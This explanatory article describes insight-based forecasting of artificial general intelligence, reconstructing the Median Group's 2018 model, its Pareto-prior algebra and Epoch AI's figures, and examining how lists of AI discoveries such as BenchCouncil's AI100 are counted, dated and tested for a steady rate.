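# Forecasting AI by counting key discoveries: insight-based models of technological progress

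## What does it mean to forecast a technology by counting insights?

An insight-based model forecasts when people will be able to build a new technology. It assumes that the technology requires a certain number of key discoveries. The forecaster lists the discoveries that researchers have already made, estimates how many more the technology needs, and uses the past pace of discovery to project how long the rest will take. The method would suit any machine whose design depends on new ideas, but its best-known use is forecasting artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a human can. The Median Group, a small research group that studies global catastrophic risks, published an insight-based model of AGI in 2018.

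Insight-based forecasts count insights, or key discoveries. The Median Group uses "insight" to mean a fundamental advance in understanding that lets a system do more without using more resources. One example is long short-term memory, a 1990s design for neural networks (programs that learn from examples by adjusting many numerical connections). It lets a network retain information across a long sequence, such as the words of a paragraph, so researchers can get more out of the same computer. Running an older design on a computer ten times as fast might also give better results, but it wouldn't add to the count because it involves no new understanding. According to Epoch AI, a research group that reviewed ten AI forecasts in 2023, the Median Group measured the pace of discovery using only insights at least as significant as long short-term memory.

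The Median Group defined the unit narrowly to track growth in understanding separately from growth in compute, the amount of calculation used to train or run a system. Either can improve an AI system, and a better test score looks the same in both cases. The group reasoned that computing power is expensive and finite, and did not expect careful use of the available machines to keep AI advancing without a paradigm shift in computing itself. If they were right, the rate of progress depends on new ideas, so it makes sense to count them. Forecasters who start from compute disagree.

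### A toy case and its four assumptions

Suppose a machine needs 20 insights. Engineers already have 15, which arrived over the past 60 years, or one every four years. Five remain, so the machine is 5 × 4 = 20 years away. The same sum in general terms is

years to wait = (required total − count) ÷ discovery rate = (20 − 15) ÷ 0.25 = 20.

The count is the number of insights found so far, and the required total is the number the machine needs. The remaining number is the required total minus the count. The discovery rate is the number of new insights per year, which is 0.25 here.

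The arithmetic is easy because it assumes that someone can count the insights, that the required total is fixed, that insights arrive at a steady rate, and that only insights are scarce.

Counting insights requires a rule for where one ends and the next begins. Some changes to the rule don't affect the forecast. If a historian splits every insight in two, the count becomes 30 out of 40, with one arriving every two years, and the remaining ten will still take 20 years. But people know the details of past discoveries and can only guess at future ones, so they may well split the past more finely. If the historian splits the 15 known insights and leaves the five unknown ones whole, the count becomes 30 out of 35, and at one every two years the predicted wait drops to ten years, only because the insights were counted differently.

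The required total is uncertain because nobody has built the machine yet. There may be more than one way to build it, and a designer might find one that needs only 18 insights, which would bring the date forward to 12 years from now. Or engineers might put all 20 insights together and find that the machine doesn't work because of a problem nobody had thought of.

The linear-growth assumption is that insights arrive at a steady rate, so their count plotted against time rises in a straight line. If five insights remain, the wait is 40 years at one insight every eight years, or ten years at one every two. Epoch AI notes that the rate may not stay steady. Discovery may slow if researchers have already found the easiest insights, or speed up as investment in research grows.

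A technology may also need things other than insights. Suppose the twentieth insight arrives on schedule, but the machine also needs a kind of computer that nobody can make for another 35 years. The wait is then 35 years, and it depends on the computer rather than the insights. Some forecasts account for this, including one reviewed by Epoch AI on whole brain emulation, the simulation of an entire human brain on a computer. That forecast gives separate dates for sufficient hardware, a project that can afford it, brain scanning at sufficient resolution and sufficient neuroscience, and uses the latest of them as the date of emulation. The toy case requires only insights, so the machine arrives with the last one.

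### From a single date to a spread of probabilities

Nobody knows how many insights AGI requires, so a forecaster has to replace the single number with a range and assign probabilities to the totals in it. Probabilities assigned before taking in further evidence are called a prior. In the earlier toy machine example, 15 insights are known and one arrives every four years. If 20 is now only the forecaster's best guess for the total, the forecaster might give it a 40% chance and spread the remaining 60% over some larger totals.

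| Required total | Forecaster's prior | Years to wait | Chance of arrival by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 40% | 20 | 40% |
| 25 | 25% | 40 | 65% |
| 30 | 20% | 60 | 85% |
| 50 | 15% | 140 | 100% |

The last column is the cumulative probability, the chance that the machine has arrived in or before a given year. The median is the date when this probability first reaches one half, which here is 40 years away. The forecaster still thinks 20 insights is the most likely total, but the median wait is twice what it was in the simple version. The average wait is even longer, at 51 years, because the small chance of needing 50 insights raises it.

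Beginners are not the only people who confuse these figures. The AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts of advanced AI, complained about coverage in *The Guardian*, *The Washington Post* and other newspapers in a January 2026 post, *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed*. The papers had compared the group's older most-likely date with the output of a newer model set to median values. The group conceded that it had not displayed its older medians very prominently. In the toy case, the same mistake would turn "20 years" into "40 years" and lead to a news story about a delay, even though the forecaster had not changed their mind.

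New evidence changes the prior. Suppose 20 years pass in the toy world, with discoveries coming at exactly the expected rate. The count reaches 20, the engineers put everything together, and the machine doesn't work. The forecaster rules out a total of 20, which had a 40% probability, and scales up the other possibilities to add to 100%: about 42% for 25 insights, 33% for 30 and 25% for 50. The median total is now 30, which is ten insights away, so the median arrival date is still 40 years off. This is good reasoning, strange as it looks, because the failure at 20 was evidence that the problem was one of the harder ones.

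In AI forecasting, a "timeline" is a forecast of when some form of advanced AI will arrive, often stated as a few points on the cumulative curve. For example, the Epoch AI review cites Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, who gave more than a 10% chance of arrival by 2036, about 50% by 2060 (the median) and about two thirds by 2100. The remaining third covers both a later arrival and no arrival at all. Another model in the review reaches only 20% by 2100, so its median is listed as later than 2100.

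A forecaster who counts insights must first choose a target, because the target determines how many insights are required. Karnofsky's dates are for "transformative AI", meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Samotsvety, a team with a strong record in forecasting contests, gave dates for a system that can pass an adversarial Turing test (in which an examiner tries hard to tell the machine from a person) against a human in the top 5% who can consult experts. Epoch AI warns that such forecasts are about slightly different things. Transforming the economy may require more or fewer discoveries than passing that test.

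### The outside view and the inside view

Forecasters also differ in the kind of evidence they use. The outside view uses broad historical patterns, such as how often something has happened before, with little or no theory of how the technology will work. The inside view uses knowledge of how the technology works and detailed data on what goes into it. Forecasters can use both. In 2018 the Median Group counted insights and also made a rough estimate of whether deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial, error and reward, could produce an AGI.

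Epoch AI classes the insight-based model as an outside view. The rate of discovery comes from the historical record, and the forecaster can get a date without naming any of the missing discoveries. Another outside-view forecast, by the researcher Tom Davidson, needs even less information. It treats research since some starting point, such as 1956, as a series of failed attempts to build advanced AI, and estimates a reasonable chance of success for the next attempt. This estimate is also a prior, corrected by a long run of failures. The outside-view label fits Davidson's method better than insight counting, because it is hard to estimate how many discoveries remain without some opinion about how AI works and what it still lacks.

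The older way to forecast AI is to reason from computing power, and the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) traces its history. In 1988 Hans Moravec compared computers with the human brain in operations per second and predicted AGI in 2010. By 1999 he had moved the date to 2040. Around 2000, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg each used the same approach and predicted the late 2020s. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report instead estimated how much compute it would take to train something like a human brain, and gave a median of 2050.

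Cotra's report also accounted for new ideas, by estimating how much algorithmic progress would reduce the compute needed. It converted that progress into an equivalent amount of extra compute, then combined it with actual compute in a single total called "effective compute". The Median Group's insight-based model did nearly the opposite, leaving out compute and counting discoveries.

More recent inside-view work looks at how AI is already affecting AI research. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), also from the AI Futures Project, offers a simple way to forecast when an "Automated Coder", an AI that could take over an AI company's programming, will arrive. It starts with the coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programming. An uplift of 1 means no help, so the forecasters subtract 1 and assume that the remainder grows exponentially. At an uplift of 1.5, for instance, the remainder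 is 0.5. The method doesn't count discoveries, and an idea affects the forecast only to the extent that it makes programmers faster.

### Where the model came from

Jessica Taylor, Jack Gallagher and Baeo Maltinsky wrote the Median Group's model. The group was new in 2018, and its researchers came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (a non-profit that works on the risks of advanced AI), Open Philanthropy and the hedge fund Numerai. Its other projects at the time included research on forest fires and on how climate change affects geopolitics.

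The work consisted of a list of major technical insights in the history of AI, with information about who discovered each, and a calculator built on that list. A user guesses what percentage of the necessary discoveries researchers have already made, and the calculator returns a forecast. The group later published a revised version of the interactive page.

The Median Group's list of AI insights goes back to China's Han Dynasty, which ended in the third century. The group found that insights had arrived at a roughly constant rate since 1945, which surprised at least one early reader. *More Insight Timelines*, a forum post that calls the work impressive, proposes similar timelines, or dated lists, for other subjects. One would cover insights in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, with some judgment about how much each insight matters. Others would cover broken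 engineering records, new scientific paradigms and new styles of art, to help with large questions such as whether physics has slowed down.

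## How does the Median Group's model turn a list of discoveries into a date?

The Median Group's calculation has four steps. The forecaster keeps only the discoveries that meet a minimum standard of importance, fits a straight line to their running total since 1945, estimates what fraction of the necessary discoveries researchers have already made, and extends the line until it reaches the required total. Wynroe, Atkinson and Sevilla (2023) described these steps in words, without formulas, in *Literature review of transformative artificial intelligence timelines*, written for Epoch AI. Their description is exact enough to reconstruct the algebra, although the Median Group's own calculator may differ in some details.

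### The minimum standard: long short-term memory

The standard is long short-term memory (LSTM), which Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published in 1997. It solved a problem with recurrent neural networks, which process a sequence one item at a time. After each word of a sentence, such a network updates a set of numbers that summarises the words so far, then uses this summary to process the next word.

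Training a recurrent network means comparing its output with the right answer, then working backwards through the sequence to find how much each connection contributed to the error. Each step back multiplies the error signal by some factor. If the factor is 0.9, then after 100 steps the signal has shrunk to 0.9^100, or about 0.00003, of its original size, and the network learns almost nothing from the early words. If the factor is 1.1, the signal grows nearly 14,000-fold and training becomes unstable. Either way, the network can't learn that a word at the start of a long passage affects one at the end.

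Hochreiter and Schmidhuber added a memory cell, a number that passes from one step to the next without shrinking or growing. Small learned components called gates control access to it. Each gate takes a value between 0 and 1, which the network works out from the current word and its summary of the earlier ones. In the form that later became standard, the rule for updating the cell is

new cell value = (forget gate × old cell value) + (input gate × new information).

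When the forget gate is at 1 and the input gate is at 0, the cell keeps its old value. A network processing "the keys that the man left on the kitchen table" can store the fact that the subject is plural, hold it through the singular nouns that follow, and use it to choose "are" over "is". A third gate, the output gate, controls when the stored value affects the rest of the network. During training, the error signal can travel back through the cell with a factor of 1 at each step, so it stays the same size even after 100 steps.

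The 1997 LSTM design had no forget gate. Other researchers, working with Schmidhuber, added it a few years later, so a historian could reasonably record one insight or two. Using the LSTM as a minimum standard excludes small refinements, such as a slightly better learning rate, but it doesn't settle cases like this one.

### Fitting the line

After removing the smaller items, the forecaster sorts the remaining insights by date and plots their running total against time. Discoveries come at irregular intervals, so the points never lie exactly on a line. Linear regression finds the line that minimizes the sum of the squared vertical gaps between the points and the line. The following made-up list shows what the method produces.

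| Year | Insights since 1945 | Height of the fitted line |
|---|---|---|
| 1955 | 4 | 3.7 |
| 1965 | 9 | 8.6 |
| 1975 | 13 | 13.6 |
| 1985 | 18 | 18.6 |
| 1995 | 24 | 23.5 |
| 2005 | 28 | 28.5 |
| 2015 | 34 | 33.5 |

This line has a slope of about 0.5, which is the discovery rate in insights per year, and it crosses zero in 1947. These two numbers define the line. The first insight on a list need not date from the year of the zero crossing, because regression fits the line to all the points together.

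The forecaster extends the line past the last point by assuming that insights will keep accumulating at a constant rate. The made-up line reaches 50 insights in 2048 and 100 in 2149. To get a date, the forecaster also needs to know how many insights AI requires.

### When the user guesses the fraction already found

The simplest way to use the model is to guess what fraction of the necessary insights researchers have already found. Call this fraction f, and call the number of years since the line crossed zero T. If the required total is R, the count so far is f × R, and the discovery rate is that count divided by T. The remaining number is (1 − f) × R. Dividing the remaining number by the rate gives

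years to wait = (1 − f) × R ÷ (f × R ÷ T) = T × (1 − f) ÷ f.

R appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels, and the user doesn't have to say whether AGI needs 50 insights or 5,000. If the line crosses zero in 1945, T was 73 years when the group published the model in 2018, and the formula gives these dates.

| Fraction found by 2018 | Years to wait | Arrival |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 8 | 2026 |
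| 80% | 18 | 2036 |
| 50% | 73 | 2091 |
| 25% | 219 | 2237 |
| 10% | 657 | 2675 |
| 5% | 1,387 | 3405 |

If someone guesses that researchers have found 50% of the insights, the model predicts that the rest will take as long as the first half did. As the guess falls below 50%, the forecast date quickly gets later. Two people who guess 80% and 81% get forecasts about one year apart, while two people who guess 10% and 11% get forecasts 66 years apart. The model is therefore most useful to someone who already thinks the work is mostly done, because its forecasts are very unstable when the guess is low.

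A user who isn't sure of the fraction can spread probability over several values. Epoch AI treats this prior as the first step in the model, with the straight line then converting it into arrival dates. The conversion is easy to write down. AGI arrives by year t if the line has reached the required total by then, and that happens if the fraction found by 2018 was at least

73 ÷ (t − 1945).

For 2050 this is 73 ÷ 105, or about 70%. The chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore the probability the user gives that, by 2018, researchers had found at least 70% of what AGI needs.

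Suppose someone gives a 20% chance to a fraction of 80%, a 50% chance to a fraction of 50%, and a 30% chance to a fraction of 10%. The cumulative probability is then 20% by 2036, 70% by 2091 and 100% by 2675, so the median is 2091. The user has to put each fraction through the formula separately. The weighted average of the fractions is 44%, which gives 2111, while the weighted average of the waits is 237 years, which gives 2255. The two dates differ because the formula turns a small fraction into a very long wait.

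### When a Pareto distribution replaces the guess

Most people have no firm view about the fraction, so the model also offers a ready-made prior, the Pareto distribution. This is a probability distribution with a minimum value and a long tail of much larger ones, and economists often use it to describe wealth. In the standard form, which doc.surf's *Pareto distribution* sets out, the chance that a quantity is no larger than x is

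1 − (minimum ÷ x)^a,

where x is at least as large as the minimum. The number a is the shape parameter. It sets how heavy the tail is, and a smaller value means a heavier tail.

In the insight-based model, the total number of insights AGI requires is uncertain. Its natural minimum is the number found so far, because if researchers already had every insight they needed, they could have built AGI by now, hardware shortages aside. With a shape parameter of 1, the total has a 50% chance of being more than double the current count and a 10% chance of being more than ten times as large. With a shape parameter of 0.5, those chances rise to 71% and 32%.

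To get from the total to a date, write the discovery rate as r. On a line that crosses zero in 1945, the count in 2018 is r × (2018 − 1945), and the count in a later year t is r × (t − 1945). AGI arrives by year t if the required total is no larger than the count in that year. Putting the two counts into the Pareto formula gives

P(arrival by t) = 1 − [r × (2018 − 1945) ÷ (r × (t − 1945))]^a.

The rate r is on the top and the bottom of the fraction, so it cancels:

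P(arrival by t) = 1 − [(2018 − 1945) ÷ (t − 1945)]^a.

For example, with a shape of 1 and t = 2091, the fraction is 73 ÷ 146, so the probability is one half and 2091 is the median.

If the total number of insights follows a Pareto distribution that starts at the present count, the chance that researchers have found less than a fraction u of them is u^a, where a is the distribution's shape. With a shape of 1, this chance equals u, so every fraction between 0 and 100% is equally likely. Choosing a shape of 1 therefore means claiming to have no idea how far along the work is. A shape below 1 makes it more likely than not that most of the insights are still missing, and a shape above 1 does the opposite.

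### What the count contributes once the slope has cancelled

The final formula contains a shape parameter and the year in which the line crosses zero, but not the number of insights on the list or the number that arrive each year. Doubling every figure in the made-up table above would double the slope, but the line would still cross zero in 1947 and every probability would stay the same.

The Pareto prior removes a difficulty from the toy case, in which a historian could halve the predicted wait by splitting each known insight in two and leaving the unknown ones whole. The prior expresses the total number of insights only as a multiple of the number known, so splitting the known insights raises the estimated total in proportion. But it does this by giving up any independent estimate of what is missing, such as the toy forecaster's belief that five specific gaps remained. The list of known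 insights can't supply that estimate.

The choice of minimum standard also affects the forecast less than it might seem to. A stricter standard that removes half the insights from every decade halves the slope of the line but doesn't change the year in which it crosses zero, so the forecast stays the same. A standard that removes a larger share of the insights from some periods than from others moves that year and changes the forecast. In the made-up list, removing half of the insights made after 1985 and none of the earlier ones shifts the year from 1947 to 1940. With a shape of 1, the median moves from 2088 to 2096. That is a small change for such a large cut, although the remaining points also fit a straight line less well.

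The count matters much more if the user states the required total as a number. Epoch AI lists the assumed number of insights needed for AGI as one of the model's main sources of uncertainty. Suppose a user is sure that the number is 200. If the list has 73 insights since 1945, at a rate of one a year, 127 remain and the wait is 127 years. If a more finely divided list of the same history has 146 insights, at two a year, 54 remain and the wait is only 27 years. A user who states a total therefore has to count insights of the same size as those on the list.

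The count still drops out if a forecaster chooses the Pareto minimum before looking at the list. Suppose the minimum is ten insights and the count turns out to be 73. Since nobody has built AGI, the forecaster rules out every total up to 73 and scales up the rest. Before this update, the chance that the total exceeds x was (10 ÷ x)^a, and the chance that it exceeds 73 was (10 ÷ 73)^a. Dividing the first by the second cancels the original minimum and gives (73 ÷ x)^a, which is a Pareto distribution with the same shape and a minimum of 73. doc.surf describes a related property of the curve as self-similarity, meaning that any segment has the same form as the others, apart from scale.

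So with a Pareto prior, the model depends mostly on how long people have been trying. If T years have passed without AGI, the chance that it arrives in the next year is 1 − [T ÷ (T + 1)]^a. If the shape a is 1, this is 1 ÷ (T + 1), or 1 in 74 for 2018. Laplace's rule of succession, a formula for estimating the chance that the next attempt at something will succeed, gives 1 ÷ (T + 2) after T failures and no successes. If each year counts as one attempt, that is 1 in 75.

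Tom Davidson's forecast treats past AI research as a run of failed attempts and starts from a generalised version of Laplace's rule. Epoch AI explains that the original rule gives a 50% chance of success on the first attempt, which is far too high for AI, so Davidson considers other starting values. His method uses no list of discoveries. With a Pareto prior, the Median Group's model is almost another version of the same calculation. Its list of insights serves mainly to set the start date and to check whether insights have arrived at a roughly steady rate.

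### Insights from before 1945

The Median Group's list begins in the Han dynasty, but the regression uses only the data since 1945. A forecaster can either start the count from zero in 1945 and treat everything earlier as background, or include the older insights in the running total, so that the line is already above zero in 1945.

Adding ten insights from before 1945 to the made-up list would raise every entry in the table by ten. The slope would stay at about 0.5 a year, because all the points would move up by the same amount. A line with that slope takes about 20 years to rise by ten insights, so it would cross zero in 1927 instead of 1947. The gap between the zero crossing and 2018 would grow from about 70 years to about 91.

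The longer gap delays every forecast. With a shape of 1, the median moves from 2088 to 2109. A user who guesses that half the insights have been found gets a similar delay of 20 years, because the second half now takes 91 years. With a shape of 0.23, the median moves about 390 years later.

This is because old insights raise the count without raising the rate of discovery. Each new discovery then increases the count by a smaller proportion, so a prior based on multiples of the count implies slower progress. On the made-up list, someone who thinks the total is twice the present count would have to wait for 35 more insights if the list left out the older ones, and 45 if it included them.

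Neither treatment is clearly right. AGI may well depend on ideas from before 1945, such as basic probability theory, so leaving them out understates the count. But hardly anyone was trying to build an intelligent machine in the Han dynasty, so the time those early ideas took to arrive is a poor guide to how fast a modern research field works. The regression accounts for this difference in pace by taking its slope from the period after 1945. It doesn't show how many older ideas belong in the total.

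### The published forecast and its shape parameter

Under the insight-based model, Epoch AI puts the probability of AGI or transformative AI at 4% by 2030, 8% by 2050 and 15% by 2100. The probability reaches 10% in 2060, and the median arrival date is after the year 3000. The table compares these figures with results from the Pareto formula for four values of the shape parameter, all using a line that crosses zero in 1945.

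| | Epoch AI's values | Shape 0.23 | Shape 0.5 | Shape 1 | Shape 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance by 2030 | 4% | 3.4% | 7.3% | 14.1% | 26.2% |
| Chance by 2050 | 8% | 8.0% | 16.6% | 30.5% | 51.7% |
| Chance by 2100 | 15% | 15.9% | 31.4% | 52.9% | 77.8% |
| Year of 10% chance | 2060 | 2060 | 2035 | 2026 | 2022 |
| Median year | after 3000 | about 3430 | 2237 | 2091 | 2048 |
| Median fraction found by 2018 | | 5% | 25% | 50% | 71% |

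A shape of about 0.23 comes very close to the published values, though an exact match would require a slightly larger number for the chance by 2030 and a slightly smaller one for the chance by 2100. Gaps of this size aren't evidence against the reconstruction, because Epoch AI filled in missing values for some forecasts by fitting a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to the available points.

The close match doesn't prove that the group used 0.23, either, because an earlier start with a lighter tail produces nearly the same forecast over the next century. If older insights push the zero point back to 1925, a shape of 0.28 fits the published figures almost as well. It gives 3.3% by 2030, 7.9% by 2050 and 16.2% by 2100, with a 10% chance by 2060 and a median of about 3030.

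If discoveries follow a straight line from 1945, AGI arrives by 2050 only if researchers had found at least 70% of the insights by 2018, so the forecast gives that an 8% chance. AGI arrives by 3000 only if they had found at least 7%. The forecast's median is after 3000, so anyone who accepts it has to believe that researchers had more likely than not found less than 7% of the insights by 2018. With a shape parameter of 0.23, the chance that they had found less than 1% is 35%.

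These beliefs, rather than the historical pace of discovery, make the published forecast so late. All four shapes in the table use the same line, but changing the shape from 0.23 to 1, which amounts to assuming complete ignorance about the fraction, makes the median date more than 1,300 years earlier. The forecaster can't use the list of past insights to choose a shape, because the shape describes discoveries that nobody has made yet.

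When the shape is small, the median is very sensitive to it, because the median wait is T × (2^(1/a) − 1), with the shape a in the exponent. Lowering the shape from 0.3 to 0.2 moves the median date from about 2681 to about 4281, but lowers the chance of AGI by 2050 only from 10% to 7%. The model's probabilities for the next few decades are therefore more useful than a median in the distant future. The average doesn't help either, because for any shape of 1 or less, the tail is so heavy that the average required total is infinite, and so is the average wait.

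The forecast also moves later with each year that passes without AGI, even if insights arrive exactly at the pace the line predicts. After eight more such years, the forecaster rules out the totals that the count has passed, and the 73 in the formula becomes 81. With a shape of 1, the median moves from 2091 to 2107, or two years later for every year that passes. With a shape of 0.23, it moves from about 3430 to about 3590, or about 20 years later for every year that passes.

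## Would two people make the same list, and does it grow in a straight line?

The start date of the Median Group's line and the evidence for a steady rate both depend on which discoveries are on the list and how each one is dated. Two careful people would almost certainly make different lists, and some of the differences are large enough to turn a straight line into a curve.

### Choosing the discoveries and their dates

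A list-maker has to decide which discoveries are important enough to include. The Median Group set the minimum at long short-term memory (LSTM), but importance has no unit of measurement, so someone has to judge whether each idea is as significant as LSTM. Using a citation threshold instead would fill the list with recent ideas, because far more people write AI papers now than in 1950 and they mostly cite recent work. BenchCouncil, an organisation that runs computing benchmarks, publishes *AI100*, a table of leading AI achievements with citation counts for most entries. The LSTM paper has 92,138 citations. Only seven other entries include a paper with at least that many, and five of those seven date from 2012 or later. Alan Turing's 1950 paper on machine intelligence has 21,510.

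The list-maker also has to decide where one idea ends and the next begins. Despite its "top 100" title, the table has 119 entries. Seven of them are the original 2014 generative adversarial network (GAN) and six variants. In a GAN, one network produces images and another tries to tell them from real ones. Four versions of R-CNN, a method for finding objects in pictures, each have their own entry. But three versions of YOLO, a rival method, share a single entry, as do OpenAI's first three GPT language models, and nothing obvious in the ideas explains the difference.

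Dates cause just as much trouble, because years can pass between the first statement of an idea and its first working use. Backpropagation, the standard way to train a neural network with several layers, is a good example. It traces the error backwards, as in the training of a recurrent network, but through layers instead of steps in a sequence. If a connection w affects a unit h in the middle of the network, and h affects the output y, the chain rule of calculus gives

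effect of w on error = (effect of y on error) × (effect of h on y) × (effect of w on h).

The training program reuses results from later layers when it reaches earlier ones, so it can adjust a very large number of connections with modest computation.

BenchCouncil dates backpropagation to both 1967, for a paper by Shun'ichi Amari with 767 citations, and 1986, for a paper by David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams with 35,330. In 1970, Seppo Linnainmaa published the general method for computing how effects carry through a chain of steps, but didn't apply it to neural networks. Yann LeCun's network for reading handwritten zip codes, an early practical success, came in 1989. The Median Group's definition doesn't settle which date to use, because it requires both new understanding and a more capable system, and the understanding came well before systems could do much more.

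The harder question with attention is how many insights to count. Early neural translation systems compressed each sentence into a fixed-length list of numbers and wrote the translation from that list, so they lost detail in long sentences. Attention keeps a separate list for every word. Before writing each word of the translation, the network gives every source word a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and uses them to take a weighted average of the lists. To write "maison" when translating "the red house" into French, it might give "house" a weight of 0.8 and split the other 0.2 between "the" and "red".

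The 2017 paper *Attention Is All You Need* introduced the Transformer, which drops the step-by-step processing of recurrent networks and relies on attention throughout. BenchCouncil lists attention under 2015 and the Transformer under 2017, then gives separate entries to BERT and GPT, two families of language model that use the Transformer. Historians could reasonably count these as one insight or four. The dates all fall between 2015 and 2018, so the choice affects only the recent end of the line.

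### Counting the AI100 by decade

These choices visibly affect the whole list. The table below counts BenchCouncil's entries by the earliest year beside each one, by the latest year, and by the earliest year again, with the seven GANs merged into one entry and the four R-CNNs into another.

| Decade | Earliest year | Latest year | Earliest year, families merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1940s | 1 | 1 | 1 |
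| 1950s | 9 | 5 | 9 |
| 1960s | 9 | 8 | 9 |
| 1970s | 6 | 7 | 6 |
| 1980s | 13 | 12 | 13 |
| 1990s | 17 | 17 | 17 |
| 2000s | 14 | 17 | 14 |
| 2010s | 47 | 46 | 38 |
| 2020–21 | 3 | 6 | 3 |

None of these columns grows in a straight line. Even after the merging, the 2010s have more than twice as many entries as any earlier decade. A straight line fitted to the running total since 1945 at the end of each decade crosses zero in about 1961. If researchers had found half the insights by 2018, using that line moves the forecast arrival of AGI from 2091 to 2075. If the pace of the 2010s continued instead, the count would double in about 25 years.

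This doesn't refute the Median Group, because BenchCouncil had different criteria: a work had to be original or pioneering, contribute significantly to the field, or be widely used or cited. Its list includes the ImageNet collection of labelled pictures, the chess computer Deep Blue and the programming language LISP, none of which is clearly an insight in the Median Group's sense. A stricter standard could straighten the line. Suppose a judge keeps half the entries from the 1950s to the 2000s, or about six per decade. The line stays straight if the judge also keeps about six of the 47 from the 2010s. That cut is severe but not absurd. Someone might keep word2vec (which represents words as lists of numbers), GANs, attention, the Transformer, diffusion models (which make images by removing noise) and the shortcut connections of ResNet, and treat the rest as refinements. Another judge might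 keep 20 and conclude that discovery is accelerating. The shape of the line therefore depends largely on where the judge sets the threshold, and the judge usually knows what shape to expect.

### How hindsight bends the line

List-makers know the work of their own time best. They can name six kinds of GAN because they have read the papers, while textbooks cover similar variations from the 1960s in a single sentence, if they are mentioned at all. This tends to make the recent part of the graph too steep.

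By contrast, lists tend to undercount the most recent years, because nobody yet knows which ideas from those years matter. BenchCouncil's entries show both patterns. By earliest date, 39 come from 2014 to 2017, or almost ten a year, but only seven come from 2018 to 2021, or fewer than two a year. BenchCouncil's *AI100* was still a draft open to comments ahead of a 2023 conference, so its compilers had only a few years to judge the latest work. Some of the drop may be real, but a list made in 2023 would probably show one even if researchers had kept up the same pace.

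A discovery can take decades to be recognized. In 1969 Kunihiko Fukushima described a network whose units output zero for any negative input and pass positive inputs through unchanged. This rule, now called ReLU, later became a standard part of deep networks. BenchCouncil counts 186 citations for Fukushima's paper and 11,109 for a 2011 paper on the same rule. A historian listing key discoveries in 1980 is unlikely to have included it, so the count for the 1960s has grown since then. The count for the 2020s will presumably grow too.

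Hindsight also leads people to leave discoveries off their lists. *More Insight Timelines* describes the Median Group's list as covering the insights required for current AI, and someone who works backwards from today's systems will tend to omit research that didn't lead to them. BenchCouncil's list has 11 entries on automated theorem proving, programming languages, knowledge representation and expert systems (programs that apply rules written down by specialists), and nine of them date from before 1980. Without these entries, the 1970s would have three discoveries instead of six, and the rise since then would look steeper. If AGI turns out to need some of that work, a list without it will understate how much researchers have already found.

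### What two lists can reveal about a third

Comparing independent lists gives an idea of how many insights both list-makers missed. Suppose one person lists 40 insights, another lists 50, and 25 appear on both lists. The second person found 25 of the first person's 40, or 62.5%. If that is also the share the second person found of all the insights anyone could name, then 50 is 62.5% of the total, and the total is 80. In general,

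estimated total = (length of one list × length of the other) ÷ number shared = (40 × 50) ÷ 25 = 80.

Ecologists use the same formula to estimate fish populations. They catch and mark some fish, release them, and see how many of the next catch have marks. The two lists together contain 65 different insights, so the formula implies that about 15 are missing from both. With samples this small, the 95% range for the total is about 67 to 92.

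The formula works only if being on one list doesn't change an insight's chance of being on the other. People who have read the same textbooks will remember the same famous discoveries. Suppose there are 120 insights, of which 40 are famous and 80 are obscure, and each list-maker includes 70% of the famous ones and 15% of the obscure ones. Each list then has 40 items, and about 21 will appear on both. The formula gives an estimate of about 75 insights, because the overlap on famous ones makes the lists seem much more complete than they are. If the list-makers are specialists from different fields, their lists will barely overlap and the estimate will be too high.

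In 2020 the researcher Eli Tyre asked publicly for an independent list of AI insights. Such a list would be useful for this check if the people answering hadn't studied the Median Group's version first. Anyone who read earlier replies before answering would also not be giving an independent sample. Even with independent lists, someone would have to decide whether "attention" on one matches "the Transformer" on the other, and a few such decisions can change the estimate a lot. In the example above, having 20 shared items instead of 25 raises the estimated total to 100.

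For testing the linear-growth assumption, whether a list is equally complete in every period matters more than how complete it is overall. If ten insights arrived in each decade, but the list-maker caught half of them in the 1950s and 90% in the 2000s, the list would show five and nine, and a constant rate would seem to accelerate. A forecaster could correct for this by estimating the overlap between lists separately for each decade, but with only a handful of shared items per decade, the corrections would be rough.

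Comparing lists can't show how many insights are still to come. The 15 insights missing from both lists in the example are past discoveries that somebody could have named.

### Testing for a steady rate

Even at a steady rate, the number of insights can vary from decade to decade. If discoveries come at random, with a constant average rate, the number per decade follows a Poisson distribution, in which the variance equals the mean. When the average is five, about three quarters of decades will have between three and seven insights. To test for a constant rate, a statistician squares the difference between each decade's count and the average, divides by the average, and adds up the results. A sum much larger than chance would produce is evidence that the rate changed.

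For the earliest-year counts from the 1950s to the 2000s, the average is 11.3 per decade and the sum is 7.2. Random arrivals at a constant rate would give a sum at least that large about one time in five, so these counts are consistent with a constant rate. Adding the 2010s raises the sum to 71, and a constant rate would give a sum that large far less than one time in a billion.

That test ignores the order of the decades, so it can miss a gradual rise. A trend test barely detects a trend in the earliest-year counts even without the 2010s. Chance alone would produce one at least that strong, in either direction, about one time in 20. With the latest-year counts, the figure is about one in 1,000. The two sets of counts differ only in whether ideas such as backpropagation are dated by their first or last listed year.

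Counts can also be too regular. The invented list used earlier to demonstrate the straight-line fit has four to six insights in every decade. Random arrivals would produce such even counts less than 2% of the time. If a real list were this even, a historian might suspect that its maker had tried, perhaps unconsciously, to represent every era equally.

Plotting a running total makes all of this harder to see, because the total can only rise and each point includes all the earlier ones. Forecasters often report R², the share of the variation in the points that a fitted line accounts for. Modis warns in *The Singularity Myth* (2006) that a high R² does not prove that a curve suits the data. For example, if the discovery rate gradually doubles over the period, a straight line through the running total still has an R² of about 0.99. A straight line through the AI100's running total has an R² of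 0.89, even though the count jumps in the last decade.

A short list of insights is not enough to tell straight-line growth from a gentle curve. If 34 insights arrive at a constant rate between 1945 and 2015, their average date should be about 1980. If the rate doubles gradually over those 70 years, the average date should be about 1984. But with only 34 insights, chance typically moves the average by three or four years in either direction. To have an 80% chance of detecting the doubling, a historian would need about 210 insights. If the rate quadrupled, about 63 would be enough to detect the change with the same probability.

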